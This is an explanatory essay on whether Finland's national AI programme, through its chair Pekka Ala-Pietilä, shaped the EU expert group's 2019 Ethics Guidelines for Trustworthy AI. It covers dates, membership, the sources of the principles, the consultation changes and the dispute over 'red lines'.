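# From Finland's AI Programme to the EU High-Level Expert Group on AI

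## The two bodies and the chair they shared

Finland's national Artificial Intelligence Programme and the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence had the same chairman, the Finnish businessman Pekka Ala-Pietilä. The Finnish programme ran from 2017 to 2019 and advised the government on how the country's companies and public services could use AI. The expert group advised the Commission, the EU's executive, from June 2018 to July 2020. It is best known for the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI of April 2019, which were voluntary. The Commission drew on them when it began to prepare a binding law, the AI Act of 2024.

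The same Finn led both bodies, and Finland started first, but whether the guidelines were a Finnish export depends on what one means by influence. Nobody disputes that he held the chair, but it is harder to establish how much say this gave him or his government over the drafting, and harder still to show that a Finnish idea ended up in the text. Much of the argument about Finnish influence depends on dates.

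### Finland's AI programme

On 18 May 2017, Mika Lintilä, Finland's Minister of Economic Affairs, appointed Ala-Pietilä to head a steering group that would draw up a national AI programme. Prime Minister Juha Sipilä's government had already made the digitalisation of industry one of its key projects, and the group's term was to end with the government's. The programme was called Tekoälyaika in Finnish, meaning "age of artificial intelligence".

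The steering group set out its commercial brief in the programme's first report, *Finland's Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), from the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment. AI and robotics should become "the cornerstones for the success of Finnish companies", and Finland should become the best country in the world at applying AI. The group focused on applying AI because it thought Finland's resources were marginal by international standards. Lintilä gave the group five tasks, which did not include ethics: survey the state of AI at home and abroad, propose a national goal, list the measures needed to reach it, design a way of carrying them out, and suggest how the group's remit and membership might grow to cover longer-term social change.

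Six of the ten steering group members, including Ala-Pietilä, came from business or investment. The others were two government officials, a professor from Aalto University and the head of VTT, a technical research centre. Three sub-groups worked under them, one on expertise and innovation, one on data and the platform economy, and one on the transformation of society and work. In all, 64 experts took part in this first phase.

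The report came out on 23 October 2017 with eight key actions. Seven mainly concerned Finland itself: use AI to make companies more competitive, use data in every sector, speed up AI adoption, secure top expertise, invest boldly, build the world's best public services, and find new ways for the public and private sectors to cooperate. As part of the investment action, the group asked for a permanent €100 million increase in innovation funding from 2019.

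The eighth action was to make Finland a trendsetter, and here the group set out its European ambitions. It argued that the EU's AI agenda and ethical codes were only just forming, so Finland "must actively influence the commission's work programme". The group wrote this more than four months before the Commission advertised for experts. It proposed AI accelerators, open platforms, test areas, centres of excellence and public-private partnership schemes as models for the rest of Europe. The list included no ethical principles, because the programme did not yet have any. On ethics, the 2017 report contains open questions (can a machine learn morals? on what values should it base its decisions?) and a promise of public discussion and further reports.

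The ministry set up an ethics sub-group in spring 2018, under Meeri Haataja of the company Saidot.ai. Another sub-group published a report on the future of work on 20 June 2018, and the programme's wider network worked on security. This work brought the total number of key actions to eleven by adding three: prepare for AI to change the nature of work, steer AI in a trust-based and human-centred direction, and prepare for security challenges. All eleven appear in the final report, *Leading the way into the age of artificial intelligence* (2019), from the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment.

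The English edition of that final report is dated 12 June 2019, two months after the expert group published its guidelines. In their preface, Ala-Pietilä and his deputy, Ilona Lundström, call for a "human-centric and trust-generating" use of AI. This closely resembles the language of the guidelines, but the Finnish programme could as easily have taken it from the expert group as the other way round. Evidence that Finland came first would have to predate the draft guidelines of December 2018, which leaves the early work of the ethics sub-group, including the AI ethics challenge it put to Finnish companies in October 2018.

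The programme's description of itself also changed. Its 2017 report was subtitled "Turning Finland into a leading country in the application of artificial intelligence". By June 2020 the ministry's Räsänen (2020) was presenting the same programme under the line "towards human-centred AI" in *Tekoälyn valkoinen kirja ja katsaus Suomen tekoälytoimiin*, a set of slides on Finnish AI policy.

### The expert group

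The Commission moved later. In October 2017 the European Council, which brings together the EU's heads of state and government, asked the Commission for a European approach to AI. The Commission opened a call for experts on 9 March 2018 and published its AI strategy on 25 April. *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019) describes the strategy's three pillars as more investment, preparation for social and economic change, and an adequate ethical and legal framework. Nathalie Smuha, a lawyer, coordinated the expert group from inside the Commission, so her account is well informed but also, in places, defends the approach it describes.

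The European Commission wanted two main reports from the group: a set of ethics guidelines, and a set of policy and investment recommendations addressed to the EU institutions and member states. It had set a good part of the agenda before Ala-Pietilä or anyone else joined. For the guidelines, its *Call for Applications for the Selection of Members* listed the subjects as fairness, safety, transparency, the future of work, democracy, and the effect of AI on the rights in the EU Charter, including privacy, dignity and non-discrimination. The experts were to start from the work of the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency and the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, the Commission's standing advisory panel on ethics.

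The European Commission called for applications to a group of up to 30 people and received nearly 500. On 14 June 2018 it announced, in *Commission appoints expert group on AI and launches the European AI Alliance* (2018), that it had appointed 52 people from academia, business and civil society. They came from 28 countries, and 44% were women.

How many of the 52 members represented industry depends on how they are classified. The day after the announcement, the trade journalist Davies (2018), in *Europe steps up focus on regulating AI*, roughly counted 15 members from universities, seven consultants or independent experts, eight from associations, five from government or regulators, and 17 from companies, including technology firms, telecoms operators and Nokia. Companies therefore held about a third of the seats. Davies did not say how many of the eight associations represented businesses,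 so industry's share could be much higher. He worried that the private sector had too few seats, whereas critics of the guidelines complained a year later that it had too many.

The timetable was tight from the start, and it slipped. In March 2018 the Commission wanted a draft of the guidelines by the summer, although it did not expect to set up the group before May (European Commission, 2018). By June it had moved the target for the draft to the end of the year. The High-Level Expert Group on AI published its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* for consultation on 18 December and the final text on 8 April 2019. The group had about nine months from its first meeting to finish the guidelines, and it also had to work on its second report during that time. Smuha concedes that members themselves heavily criticised the schedule.

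The group split into two working groups, one for the ethics guidelines and one for policy and investment, each with its own chair and rapporteur. The whole group had to adopt its reports by consensus if it could. Otherwise it could vote by simple majority, and members who lost the vote could attach their reasons. Under these rules, a chair could set the pace, broker wording and decide when to end a discussion, but he couldn't dictate a text to the other 51 members.

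### Ala-Pietilä and his appointment

Ala-Pietilä worked at Nokia, the Finnish telecoms company, from 1984 to 2005. According to the biography published by Sitra, Finland's public innovation fund, he joined Nokia's group executive board in 1992, ran its mobile phone business until 1998, and then became president of the whole corporation. He co-founded the company Blyk and led it from 2006 to 2011. After that he was mostly a board member, chairing the packaging company Huhtamäki and the media and learning company Sanoma. He also sat on the supervisory board of the German software company SAP from 2002 to 2021, which the OECD's speaker biography, *Pekka Ala-Pietilä*, confirms. He was therefore on SAP's board in June 2018, when the company also had an employee in the expert group. He was still chairing the Finnish programme at that time, and he chaired both it and the expert group for about a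 year.

Under the terms of the call, the Commission's digital department, DG Connect, would appoint the chair from among the members "upon recommendation from the group". The announcement of 14 June names no chair, but on 15 June, twelve days before the group first met, Davies reported that Ala-Pietilä would head it. The agenda for that meeting, the European Commission's *High Level Expert Group on AI* (2018), lists "appointment of the chair" in an opening session run by Khalil Rouhana, the deputy head of DG Connect. The European Commission's *Minutes of the High Level Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) records in one sentence that Rouhana announced the appointment and invited Ala-Pietilä to chair the rest of the day. It mentions no recommendation, rival candidate or vote. Members may have given their view in writing beforehand, but it looks as if the Commission had made the choice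 before the group met.

The Commission gave no reason for choosing him in any of these documents. Lucilla Sioli, its director for AI, confirmed the appointment that September in a blog post, *First workshop of the High-Level Expert Group on AI*, but moved on to the working groups without explaining the choice. His Finnish post is an obvious possible reason, since very few people in Europe had run a national AI programme by early 2018. But his two decades at Nokia and long experience of chairing boards would also have recommended him.

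### What the guidelines contain

The guidelines address "AI practitioners", meaning the people and organisations that develop AI systems, put them into service or use them in their work, but not consumers. The central term is trustworthy AI, which has three components. AI should be lawful (complying with existing law), ethical (respecting ethical principles and values) and robust, both technically and in its social setting, because a system built with good intentions can still do harm.

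From there the text runs from the abstract to the concrete in three chapters. The first derives four ethical principles from fundamental rights: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability (roughly, that people can find out how a system works and why it reached a decision). The second turns the principles into seven requirements, which the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) summarises along these lines:

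1. Human agency and oversight: people can make informed decisions, and a human supervises the system.
2. Technical robustness and safety: the system is accurate, resists attack and has a fallback plan.
3. Privacy and data governance: personal data stay protected, and someone controls the quality of the data and access to them.
4. Transparency: it is possible to trace and explain what the system did, and people know when they are dealing with a machine.
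5. Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: developers avoid unfair bias, make the system accessible to disabled people and involve those it affects.
6. Societal and environmental well-being: the benefits extend to society at large, the environment and future generations.
7. Accountability: auditors can examine the system, someone answers for its results, and people can obtain redress.

The third chapter is an assessment list, with questions under each requirement for practitioners to ask about their own systems. The principle of explicability, for example, becomes the requirement of transparency, and then a set of questions that a developer can answer. The group regarded the list as unfinished in April 2019. It invited organisations to test it between June and December of that year and issued a final version in July 2020.

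The guidelines are not binding, so a company that ignored them in 2019 risked some embarrassment but no penalty. Smuha points out that a Commission expert group cannot make law. The Commission had also stated in its call that the group's reports would not commit it to any particular follow-up. The "lawful" component adds no new duty, since it only refers practitioners to laws that already apply to them.

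After the first year the Commission extended the group's mandate by another, and the group used the time mainly for the trial of the assessment list and a further report on individual sectors, according to the European Commission. The main dates for both bodies are these:

| Date | Finland's AI programme | The expert group |
|---|---|---|
| 18 May 2017 | Lintilä appoints the steering group under Ala-Pietilä | |
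| 23 October 2017 | First report, with eight key actions | |
| 9 March 2018 | | Commission opens the call for experts |
| Spring 2018 | Ethics sub-group begins | |
| 25 April 2018 | | Commission publishes its AI strategy |
| 14 June 2018 | | Commission names the 52 members |
| 20 June 2018 | Report on the future of work | |
| 27 June 2018 | | First meeting; Ala-Pietilä becomes chair |
| October 2018 | AI ethics challenge to companies | Meeting in Helsinki, alongside the member states' AI group |
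| 18 December 2018 | | Draft guidelines |
| 8 April 2019 | | Final guidelines |
| 12 June 2019 | Final report (English edition), with eleven key actions | |
| 26 June 2019 | | Policy and investment recommendations; trial of the assessment list begins |
| July 2020 | | Final assessment list; mandate ends |

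## The case that Finland shaped the guidelines

The case for Finnish influence starts in October 2017, when Ala-Pietilä's steering group set a goal of influencing the Commission's work programme while ethical codes for AI were still taking shape. Eight months later the Commission put him in charge of the experts who would write such a code. Before the experts published their draft in December 2018, Finland's prime minister had agreed a joint statement on AI with the French president, its government had hosted a European ministerial conference on AI, and its AI programme had begun signing up companies to write their own ethical principles. Trust then became the central idea of both the guidelines and the Finnish programme.

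Supporters of this case can add that a chairman does much of his work in unrecorded conversations. It would be unreasonable to demand a document that traces a sentence from a Finnish text to a European one. Still, some of these links are much stronger than others, and several show only that Finns were present.

### The aim of 2017

In the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment's 2017 report, the heading for the steering group's European plans put Finland "in the driver's seat" in drawing up a European AI agenda. The group wanted a say in the direction of AI and the digital economy in the EU, and in the rules for both. It assigned this work to the ministries, which prepare Finland's positions on EU policy, and to Team Finland, a network that promotes Finnish business abroad. It also wanted to make leading Finnish experts better known in international networks and institutions, an aim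 that Ala-Pietilä's appointment closely matches.

The Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment later treated the appointment as a result. Reviewing this part of the programme in its 2019 final report, it listed Finland's visibility "in the lead" of the expert group among the actions taken, but did not claim any part in choosing him. Finland wanted influence and was pleased to have it, but these reports do not show that the government won him the job.

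The aim was also largely commercial. In the same 2017 passage, the steering group urged Finland to "aggressively productise and market" its strengths in digital infrastructure. A country with digital services to sell has good reason to want to influence the rules, whatever their content.

### The people in both bodies

Ala-Pietilä is by far the strongest link. He chaired the Finnish steering group and sat on the programme's sub-group for data and the platform economy. Meeri Haataja, who ran Finland's work on AI ethics as chair of the ethics sub-group, was also a member there, so he had easy access to her.

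The chairman had to bring the 52 people in the expert group to agreement, and Smuha describes repeated rewording over nine meetings. Every member signed the guidelines, and none attached a dissenting opinion. He probably deserves much of the credit for this because he ran the process well, but an equally skilful chairman from another country might have got the same text signed.

Leo Kärkkäinen also belonged to both bodies. In the Finnish programme he was one of three Nokia employees on the sub-group for expertise and innovation. The European Files' *Artificial Intelligence, a digital, industrial and societal revolution* (2018), a magazine issue on EU policy, lists him on its contents page as co-lead of Nokia's chief AI office and head of a deep learning group at Nokia Bell Labs, the company's research arm. His article in the issue was about AI in health care. Neither he nor Ala-Pietilä sat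 on the ethics sub-group. Kärkkäinen's nearest connection to it was Samuli Savo of the forestry company Stora Enso, who served on that sub-group as well as Kärkkäinen's.

Haataja took her work on ethics elsewhere, to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a global association that develops technical standards. As director of AI at OP, a large Finnish financial group, she had begun to wonder how to convince customers that the company used their data for their benefit. The IEEE made her chair of a programme to create an ethics certification process for AI. In January 2019, in Finland.fi's *Finnish specialist helps make artificial intelligence human-centric*, she called the EU an important pioneer but pointed out that the IEEE's standards and certificates were for the whole world.

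Her career complicates the case that Finland shaped the guidelines. She has the best claim to have carried Finnish AI ethics abroad, but she took it to an engineers' association, while Ala-Pietilä and Kärkkäinen came to the expert group from the business and technical side of the programme.

Another Finn, Janne Känkänen, chaired the EU's High Level Working Group on Competitiveness and Growth, which discussed the coordinated plan on AI. That plan, which was separate from the guidelines, set out what the Commission and the member states would do themselves. His post gave Finland a say in EU policy on AI, but not in drafting the guidelines.

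### The French statement and the Helsinki meetings

In August 2018 Prime Minister Juha Sipilä and President Emmanuel Macron of France agreed a joint statement on AI in Helsinki. According to the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment, they urged EU member states to take a more systematic approach to the opportunities of AI and to respond to citizens' concerns, including ethical ones. The statement came early enough that it could have influenced the guidelines, since the expert group had met only once and had no draft. But the leaders were addressing governments, and the Commission had already ordered the guidelines. The ministry also acknowledges that France had made ethics one of the highest priorities of its AI programme, so the ethical part of the statement may have come as much from France as from Finland.

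The AI Forum followed in October. Mika Lintilä, the minister who had launched the Finnish programme, hosted it with two members of the Commission: Jyrki Katainen, a former prime minister of Finland, and Mariya Gabriel, the commissioner for the digital economy. Political leaders from 22 countries in and around Europe discussed how Europe's strengths in AI differed from those of the United States and China, and how AI might affect human rights and democracy.

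Alongside the forum, the expert group met the member states' AI group, which consisted of senior officials from the EU countries, Norway and Switzerland. Smuha mentions this meeting in a footnote but doesn't say what came of it. By Smuha's dates, the experts met nine times before adopting the guidelines, and the October meeting was the third, about ten weeks before the draft came out. This was a good time to host for a government that wanted to influence the text. The national officials gave their views on the draft itself at a second meeting, in January 2019, where Finland was one of about thirty countries.

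That same month the Finnish programme held its own workshop in Helsinki on the draft. The ministry reports "some encouraging feedback" from it but mentions no changes requested by participants. The Commission's open consultation drew over 500 comments, so one approving workshop probably had little influence.

Laura Halenius, a specialist at the innovation fund Sitra, provides better evidence of what Finns wanted from the text. In *Ethical AI requires ethical data*, she wrote that the expert group had done "an excellent job" on the reliable use of AI, but she complained that the draft did not deal with the ethics of collecting data. She argued that few people understand the terms of use they accept, and that their consent can license a company to gather data for years. She also worried about how much data companies collect, and that people who use digital services less than average are left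 out of the data on which governments base decisions.

The final guidelines have a requirement on privacy and data governance, with headings for respect for privacy, the quality and integrity of data, and access to data, but none for data collection. A specialist at a Finnish public fund had to ask for her priority in the public consultation, like anyone else, and did not clearly get it. This suggests that having a Finnish chairman did not give Finnish institutions a very direct way to influence the text.

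### The AI ethics challenge

The challenge that the ethics sub-group launched in October 2018 is the best candidate for a Finnish idea that predates the draft guidelines. Haataja's nine colleagues in the sub-group included a philosopher from the University of Helsinki, an official from the city of Porvoo, and employees of Stora Enso, the retailer Kesko and the health-care company Terveystalo. The group thought that the international debate wrongly set ethics against innovation, and it wanted every company in Finland that developed or used AI to put responsibility for it on the agenda.

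Taking part in the challenge required fairly little. Each organisation committed to developing ethical principles for its own use of AI. The sub-group published materials to help participants start drafting and brought them together to learn from one another, but it did not give them a common code. The Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment mentions no deadline, inspection or penalty.

The ministry puts the number of participants at 66 or "more than 66", and its list of 11 March 2019 has 67 names. The participants range from large industrial firms such as Wärtsilä and Neste to small AI consultancies, and include the Finnish businesses of Microsoft and PwC. The ministry usually calls them companies, but they also include the tax administration, the social insurance institution and the city of Espoo.

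Many of the participants already had ties to the programme. Five of the ten members of the ethics sub-group worked for organisations on the list. Sanoma, which Ala-Pietilä chaired, took part, and so did SAP, where he sat on the supervisory board. Nokia is not on the list, even though three of its employees had served on the programme's sub-group for expertise and innovation.

A little over three months later, the programme asked the companies how the challenge had affected them. All those that replied said they had started to create ethical principles since joining, and many planned to apply them outside Finland too. The ministry concluded from this that the challenge had already affected international operations.

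The survey cannot support that conclusion, because a plan to apply principles abroad has not yet affected anything. The ministry does not state how many companies replied, and those that had done nothing had the least reason to reply. The replies were self-reported, and "started to create" could mean anything from a single meeting to a finished policy. The ministry also gives no comparison with companies outside the challenge, some of which may have been writing AI principles at the time too. The survey does show that some Finnish companies took up the subject, but only after the expert group had published its draft.

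Smuha, the expert group's coordinator, knew about the challenge. She cites it, along with work in Denmark, Britain and Germany, as an example of what countries were already doing about AI ethics. But she was writing in 2019, after the guidelines had come out, so this does not prove that the experts used it while drafting. She thought such efforts were good for the debate, but that with so many sets of principles in circulation, a company operating in the EU could not tell which to follow. The guidelines were supposed to clear up that confusion, and the challenge, under which 67 organisations would each write their own principles, was if anything adding to it.

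### The arguments they shared

Ala-Pietilä and Lundström called for human-centred AI in their preface to the Finnish programme's final report. They argued that the technology could create growth and well-being but also raised new ethical problems, and that people's choices would determine its effects. They also thought that other countries could learn from Finland, because its programme had grown out of practical work and the needs of those involved. They did not mention the expert group.

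Raskulla's study of the programme's ethics, *Suomen tekoälyohjelman 2017–2019 eettiset ulottuvuudet* (2019), dates the original Finnish edition of that report to 14 March 2019, before the final guidelines but almost three months after the draft. In the report, the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment calls the draft "an excellent basis for national application".

In the preface to the 2017 report, the same two people had asked how the state could support companies, what businesses could do with public data, and how AI would affect individuals, work and society. They did not mention ethics or trust, so the preface does not show that Ala-Pietilä used the language of trust before he joined the expert group.

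Other Finns had used that language earlier. Raskulla cites a 2018 report on information policy from the Finnish Ministry of Finance, which treats trust as a condition for better services and greater competitiveness. By its final report in 2019, the programme had turned this into an economic strategy. It argued that Finland could offer itself as an international test site for putting AI ethics into practice because more than four in five Finns trust their fellow citizens, the highest share in the EU. It also argued that clear rules would make the market more predictable and so lead to growth. Haataja similarly told Finland.fi that the data economy would disappoint unless people trusted that AI served their well-being.

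The expert group reasoned in the same way. Sabine Theresia Köszegi, an Austrian member, wrote that in difficult discussions she reminded herself of a line in the guidelines that made trustworthy AI "our north star", because people can get the full benefits of AI only if they trust it. The Commission liked the argument too, and Fortune (2019) quoted its vice-president for digital matters, the Estonian Andrus Ansip, as saying that ethical AI could become "a competitive advantage for Europe". The Finnish and European arguments are alike, but so many people were making them by 2019 that the resemblance is weak evidence of who had them first.

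The phrase "human-centred AI" is even weaker evidence, because it was already common in Brussels by September 2018, three months before the draft guidelines. In that month's issue of The European Files, the head of a technology trade association and a Czech member of the European Parliament both used a version of it in their article titles, and Gabriel wanted "humans in command at every step". Lintilä's article in the same issue was titled "The Finnish initiative on AI startups".

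The Finnish programme and the expert group also meant different things by "human-centred". The experts derived their principles from fundamental rights, such as dignity, freedom and equality. Raskulla argues that in the Finnish final report the term is largely a synonym for "customer-centred". In her reading, people appear there mainly as users of services, workers and entrepreneurs, and privacy gets more attention than any other right because companies need people to share their data. The programme's motto was that AI is the new electricity, but she thought the programme treated AI more like a new Nokia.

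The guidelines' preference for practical tools over abstract principles is stronger evidence of Finnish influence. The Finnish programme was about applying AI from the start, and its ethics sub-group gave companies materials to use. The guidelines end with an assessment list. However, the Commission had asked for practical guidance before Ala-Pietilä arrived. According to Smuha, it wanted the experts to build on existing, more abstract codes and go beyond them.

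The closest match to the guidelines in the Finnish documents is a passage from the programme's report on the future of work, which came out a week before the expert group first met. As Raskulla quotes it, a vision of a good AI society should contain values to guide the use of technology, and principles, rules and practices derived from those values. The chapters of the guidelines follow a similar order. Ala-Pietilä chaired the programme that produced the passage, so he may well have had it in mind. But this order is also a common way to organise a code of ethics, and the Finnish report gave the experts no finished model to copy, since it noted that a comprehensive vision was still missing.

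## The case that the content came from elsewhere

When the expert group first met in June 2018, Finland's AI programme had no ethical principles to offer it. In its 2017 report, the programme's steering group had only asked a few open questions about machines and morals. None of the programme's three original sub-groups dealt with ethics, and the ethics sub-group had only just started work. By the time it launched its AI ethics challenge in October, the experts had met at least twice and were due to publish a draft by the end of the year. Companies were also asked to write their own principles for the challenge, so it gave the experts no text to borrow.

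This objection from timing isn't conclusive, because members of the ethics sub-group could have passed ideas to Ala-Pietilä in conversation that summer. But the written evidence mostly suggests influence in the opposite direction. In its final report, the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment praised the draft guidelines as an excellent basis for national use, which suggests that ideas were moving from Brussels to Helsinki. This praise is slightly weaker evidence because the same man chaired both bodies. Within twelve months, the ministry wanted companies to regulate themselves on ethics and the public sector to apply ethical principles through a project called AuroraAI. It also proposed the digital economy as a key theme for Finland's coming presidency of the EU. If the ministry had seen AI ethics as the programme's main contribution to Europe, it would probably have proposed that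 instead.

### Where the principles came from

In its draft guidelines, the High-Level Expert Group on AI set out five principles: do good (beneficence), do no harm (non-maleficence), preserve human agency (autonomy), be fair (justice) and operate transparently (explicability). The group acknowledged that a project called AI4People had "proposed and justified" them.

AI4People had published its framework in 2018 in a paper by the Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi and twelve co-authors. They had surveyed the nine principles of the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies and 36 others, from sources that included a committee of the British House of Lords and the engineers' association IEEE. They found that these fitted under four principles that Tom Beauchamp and James Childress had proposed for medicine, and they added a fifth, explicability, to suit AI. Floridi and one of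 his co-authors, Virginia Dignum, were also members of the expert group, where they could argue for the framework.

The word "explicability" is especially good evidence of borrowing. The experts noted that the literature normally used "explainability", and they credited AI4People with the broader term, which covers accountability as well as transparency. Many people in Brussels were talking about trust and human-centred AI in 2018, but few about explicability, and the word survived into the final guidelines. The principles of autonomy, harm and fairness also survived, under slightly different names. Only beneficence disappeared, and Smuha counts it among the points that members disputed most.

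The European Group on Ethics also influenced the text directly. One of its representatives presented its statement on AI at the experts' first meeting, and Smuha describes this as their first theoretical input. The group had based the statement's nine principles on the EU treaties and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The experts started from the same rights and tried to derive practical guidance from them. In their example, human dignity means that every person has inherent value, so people should be free to make choices about their own lives, which is the principle of autonomy. To put autonomy into practice, a developer needs people's informed consent. Smuha thinks that starting from fundamental rights did a lot to help such a varied group agree.

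The experts also traced "human-centric" to two legal sources, neither of which came from Finland. They presented it as the common thread of the rights in the Charter, and they pointed to a 1997 Council of Europe convention on biology and medicine, which had already established the "primacy of the human being" in the face of new technology.

Even the closest match with a Finnish document has another explanation. The experts moved from values to practices in the same order as the Finnish report on the future of work, but they credited that step to Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher of technology who had described in 2013 how to turn values into design requirements.

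One plan in the draft does somewhat resemble a Finnish one. About two months after Finland began signing up companies for its ethics challenge, the experts promised a mechanism for organisations to formally endorse the guidelines. They may have got the idea from Ala-Pietilä. But inviting organisations to sign a voluntary code is common, and the Finnish participants promised to write principles, whereas the European ones would endorse existing principles.

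### What the consultation changed

The public had six weeks to comment on the draft, until 1 February 2019. The group then had to work through more than 500 comments quickly. Metzinger (2019), a German member, included the group's timetable in his slides for a European Parliament event that March. By 14 February, thirteen days after the deadline, the group was meant to have a revised draft and to aim for agreement in principle on the first two chapters.

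Even so, the comments changed the text. The draft had given trustworthy AI two components, "ethical purpose" and technical robustness, and had put obedience to the law under the first. Many commenters complained that this confused law with ethics, and some suspected the group of offering ethics as a substitute for regulation. The group asked a small legal task force to review the document, and "lawful" became a separate component. Commenters also wanted to know what to do when two principles conflict, so the group added a section on trade-offs. It dropped the aim of trustworthy AI "made in Europe" because the guidelines should also cover systems that Europeans use but others build.

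The list of requirements also changed, from ten in the draft to seven. The group mostly merged requirements in pairs, such as robustness with safety, and added one on societal and environmental well-being. Smuha doesn't trace any of these changes to a particular country.

One Finnish request can be traced from the draft to the final text. Halenius, of the Finnish fund Sitra, complained that the draft ignored the ethics of collecting data. This was a little unfair. Under "do no harm", the experts had already warned that people can be harmed by how others collect, store or use data about them. They wanted developers to gather training data in a way that avoids discrimination, manipulation and negative profiling. But they dealt with collection only in passing. In its summary of the draft's requirements, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *European Commission Proposes Ethical Guidelines for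 AI* (2019) highlights "complete" data sets, proper data governance and full compliance with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

In the final text, the group combined data governance and privacy in one requirement. According to a Commission summary of that text in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Commission takes forward its work on ethical guidelines*, citizens will have "full control over their own data", and it will not be used to harm them or discriminate against them. Full control is close to what Halenius wanted, but her specific worries, such as unreadable terms of use and consent that lasts for years, are not in the summary. The protection against discrimination was in the draft before she wrote. The text may have moved slightly in her direction, but that was also the direction of existing EU law.

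### The red lines

The group's critics cared more about what it had taken out. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, was one of only four ethicists among the 52 members. He and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, were responsible for defining red lines. According to Klöver and Fanta's *No red lines*, the two men held several workshops and drew up a list that included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automatic face recognition to identify people, and AI systems that operate in disguise. Industry members then pushed the group to delete the term "red lines", and neither it nor "non-negotiable" appears in the final guidelines.

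In April 2019 Metzinger published his complaint in the German newspaper Der Tagesspiegel, in an article titled *Ethics washing made in Europe*. He used "ethics washing" to mean companies or politicians organising debates about ethics to delay or replace regulation.

In Metzinger's account in EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022), the chairman, Ala-Pietilä, told him after several meetings to remove any reference to "non-negotiable" uses of AI. Metzinger said that industry members had also threatened to leave unless the word was removed. EUobserver doesn't quote Ala-Pietilä or give his side, so he may have been making a request rather than giving an order. It is also unclear which came first. If the ultimatum did, he was probably trying to hold the group together, but if he spoke first, he was taking industry's side before anyone had forced him to.

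The main change came before the public saw the text. The Michael Dukakis Institute's *Tech companies shaping the rules governing AI*, a repost of a May 2019 Wired article, reports that the proposed red lines had already become "critical concerns" in the December draft. The members who opposed red lines had therefore got most of what they wanted by then. Microsoft, which had no seat of its own in the group, welcomed the change in the consultation.

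Another witness besides Metzinger, Ursula Pachl, represented the European consumer organisation BEUC. She told Klöver and Fanta that the term disappeared because Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl had made sure of it. Bonefeld-Dahl was the director of DigitalEurope, a lobby association whose members include Google, Microsoft and SAP. She declined to comment to Klöver and Fanta, but told Wired that the group's work had been balanced. In DigitalEurope's *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019), she called the result a breakthrough by "a very diverse multi-stakeholder group". Later academic accounts such as *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021) retell Metzinger's version, so they don't add independent evidence.

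Industry had enough members in the group to resist. Klöver and Fanta count 23 members from companies and 26, exactly half the group, when lobby associations are included. They also note that SAP was in effect represented three times, through its own employee, through DigitalEurope and through Ala-Pietilä's seat on its supervisory board. But the Commission had chosen the members. EUobserver found internal documents in which the Commission had originally planned for more experts from civil society and fewer from business.

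Smuha answers the charge of industry control by pointing to the consensus rule, under which no camp could impose its views on the others. Even Metzinger signed, without a dissenting opinion. Smuha adds that the members often didn't divide along stakeholder lines on the most controversial points.

This is a good reply to the claim that industry wrote the guidelines, but it works less well for the red lines. Consensus prevents a camp from imposing its own text, but it also helps that camp keep other people's text out, and a threat to leave carries more weight when the group wants every member to sign. The first page of the guidelines also makes clear that signing didn't mean agreeing with everything. Smuha gives beneficence and artificial general intelligence (a hypothetical AI that could learn any intellectual task a human can) as examples of disputes that cut across the camps. She does not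 give the red lines as an example.

On artificial general intelligence, the evidence supports her. Metzinger and others had written a section on long-term risks, such as AI systems that become conscious or develop their own morality. A co-founder of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk was in the group, and two of the centre's researchers advised the experts. The members argued about the subject until the last hour of their last meeting. According to Klöver and Fanta, two academics, Floridi and Dignum, threatened to withdraw if these concerns stayed in, and the group reduced the concerns to a footnote. EUobserver points out that Google and Microsoft funded Floridi's laboratory, but he denied that funders influenced his work.

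Industry also lost some arguments. When Google's representative proposed copying part of the company's ethics guidelines into the text, other members refused. *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* (2019) points out that the same expert group used the language of red lines in its June 2019 policy recommendations, with examples of uses to prohibit. If the companies had a firm veto in April, it is odd that they gave way eleven weeks later. Perhaps they minded less because the recommendations were addressed to governments, whereas companies were supposed to apply the guidelines themselves.

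The final guidelines treat some rights, such as human dignity, as absolute, so Metzinger exaggerated when he told Wired that "everything is up for negotiation" in them. They also say that if a developer can find no ethically acceptable trade-off, the system "should not proceed in that form". The group kept this general rule for stopping but removed the list of cases in which everyone would have to stop. Developers decide whether the rule applies to them, and they have an interest in deciding that it doesn't.

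Stamboliev and Christiaens (2024), in *How empty is Trustworthy AI?*, reach a verdict similar to Metzinger's by analysing the language of the guidelines. They argue that "trustworthy AI" is an open-ended term that unites lawyers, ethicists and industry behind one project, in which industry's demands take priority. They link these camps to the guidelines' three components: lawful, ethical and robust. The link is ingenious, but the draft guidelines had only two components, and the group separated out the third because commenters thought the draft muddled law and ethics.

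Metzinger thought well of much of the result. In Der Tagesspiegel he called it a compromise he was not proud of, but also "the best in the world on the subject". Haggstrom (2019), who had worked with him on passages that the group didn't adopt, quotes him as calling the basis in European fundamental values "excellent" and the choice of principles "at least acceptable". But he thought the group had destroyed the substance on long-term risks and concrete uses.

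In the extracts from his article in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he dismisses the guidelines' central term, trustworthy AI, as "conceptual nonsense", because only people can be trustworthy. Yet in a 2021 interview with the German magazine Forschung & Lehre, he said that the basic European idea was exactly right, and that ethically trustworthy technology could give Europe an edge over the United States and China. Even the guidelines' best-known critic therefore shared the Finnish programme's economic argument.

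### What the chairman could decide

Ala-Pietilä had less control over the text than his title suggests. Nozha Boujemaa chaired the working group that drafted the guidelines, and the consensus rule kept Ala-Pietilä from imposing a principle or overruling an objection.

If consensus had failed, a majority vote would have needed 27 of the 52 members. Klöver and Fanta counted 26 members from industry and 26 others, so a vote on the red lines would have depended on a few people voting against their own side. Bergmann, who worked for a company and had helped write the red lines, might have been one of them. The group adopted the guidelines by consensus instead.

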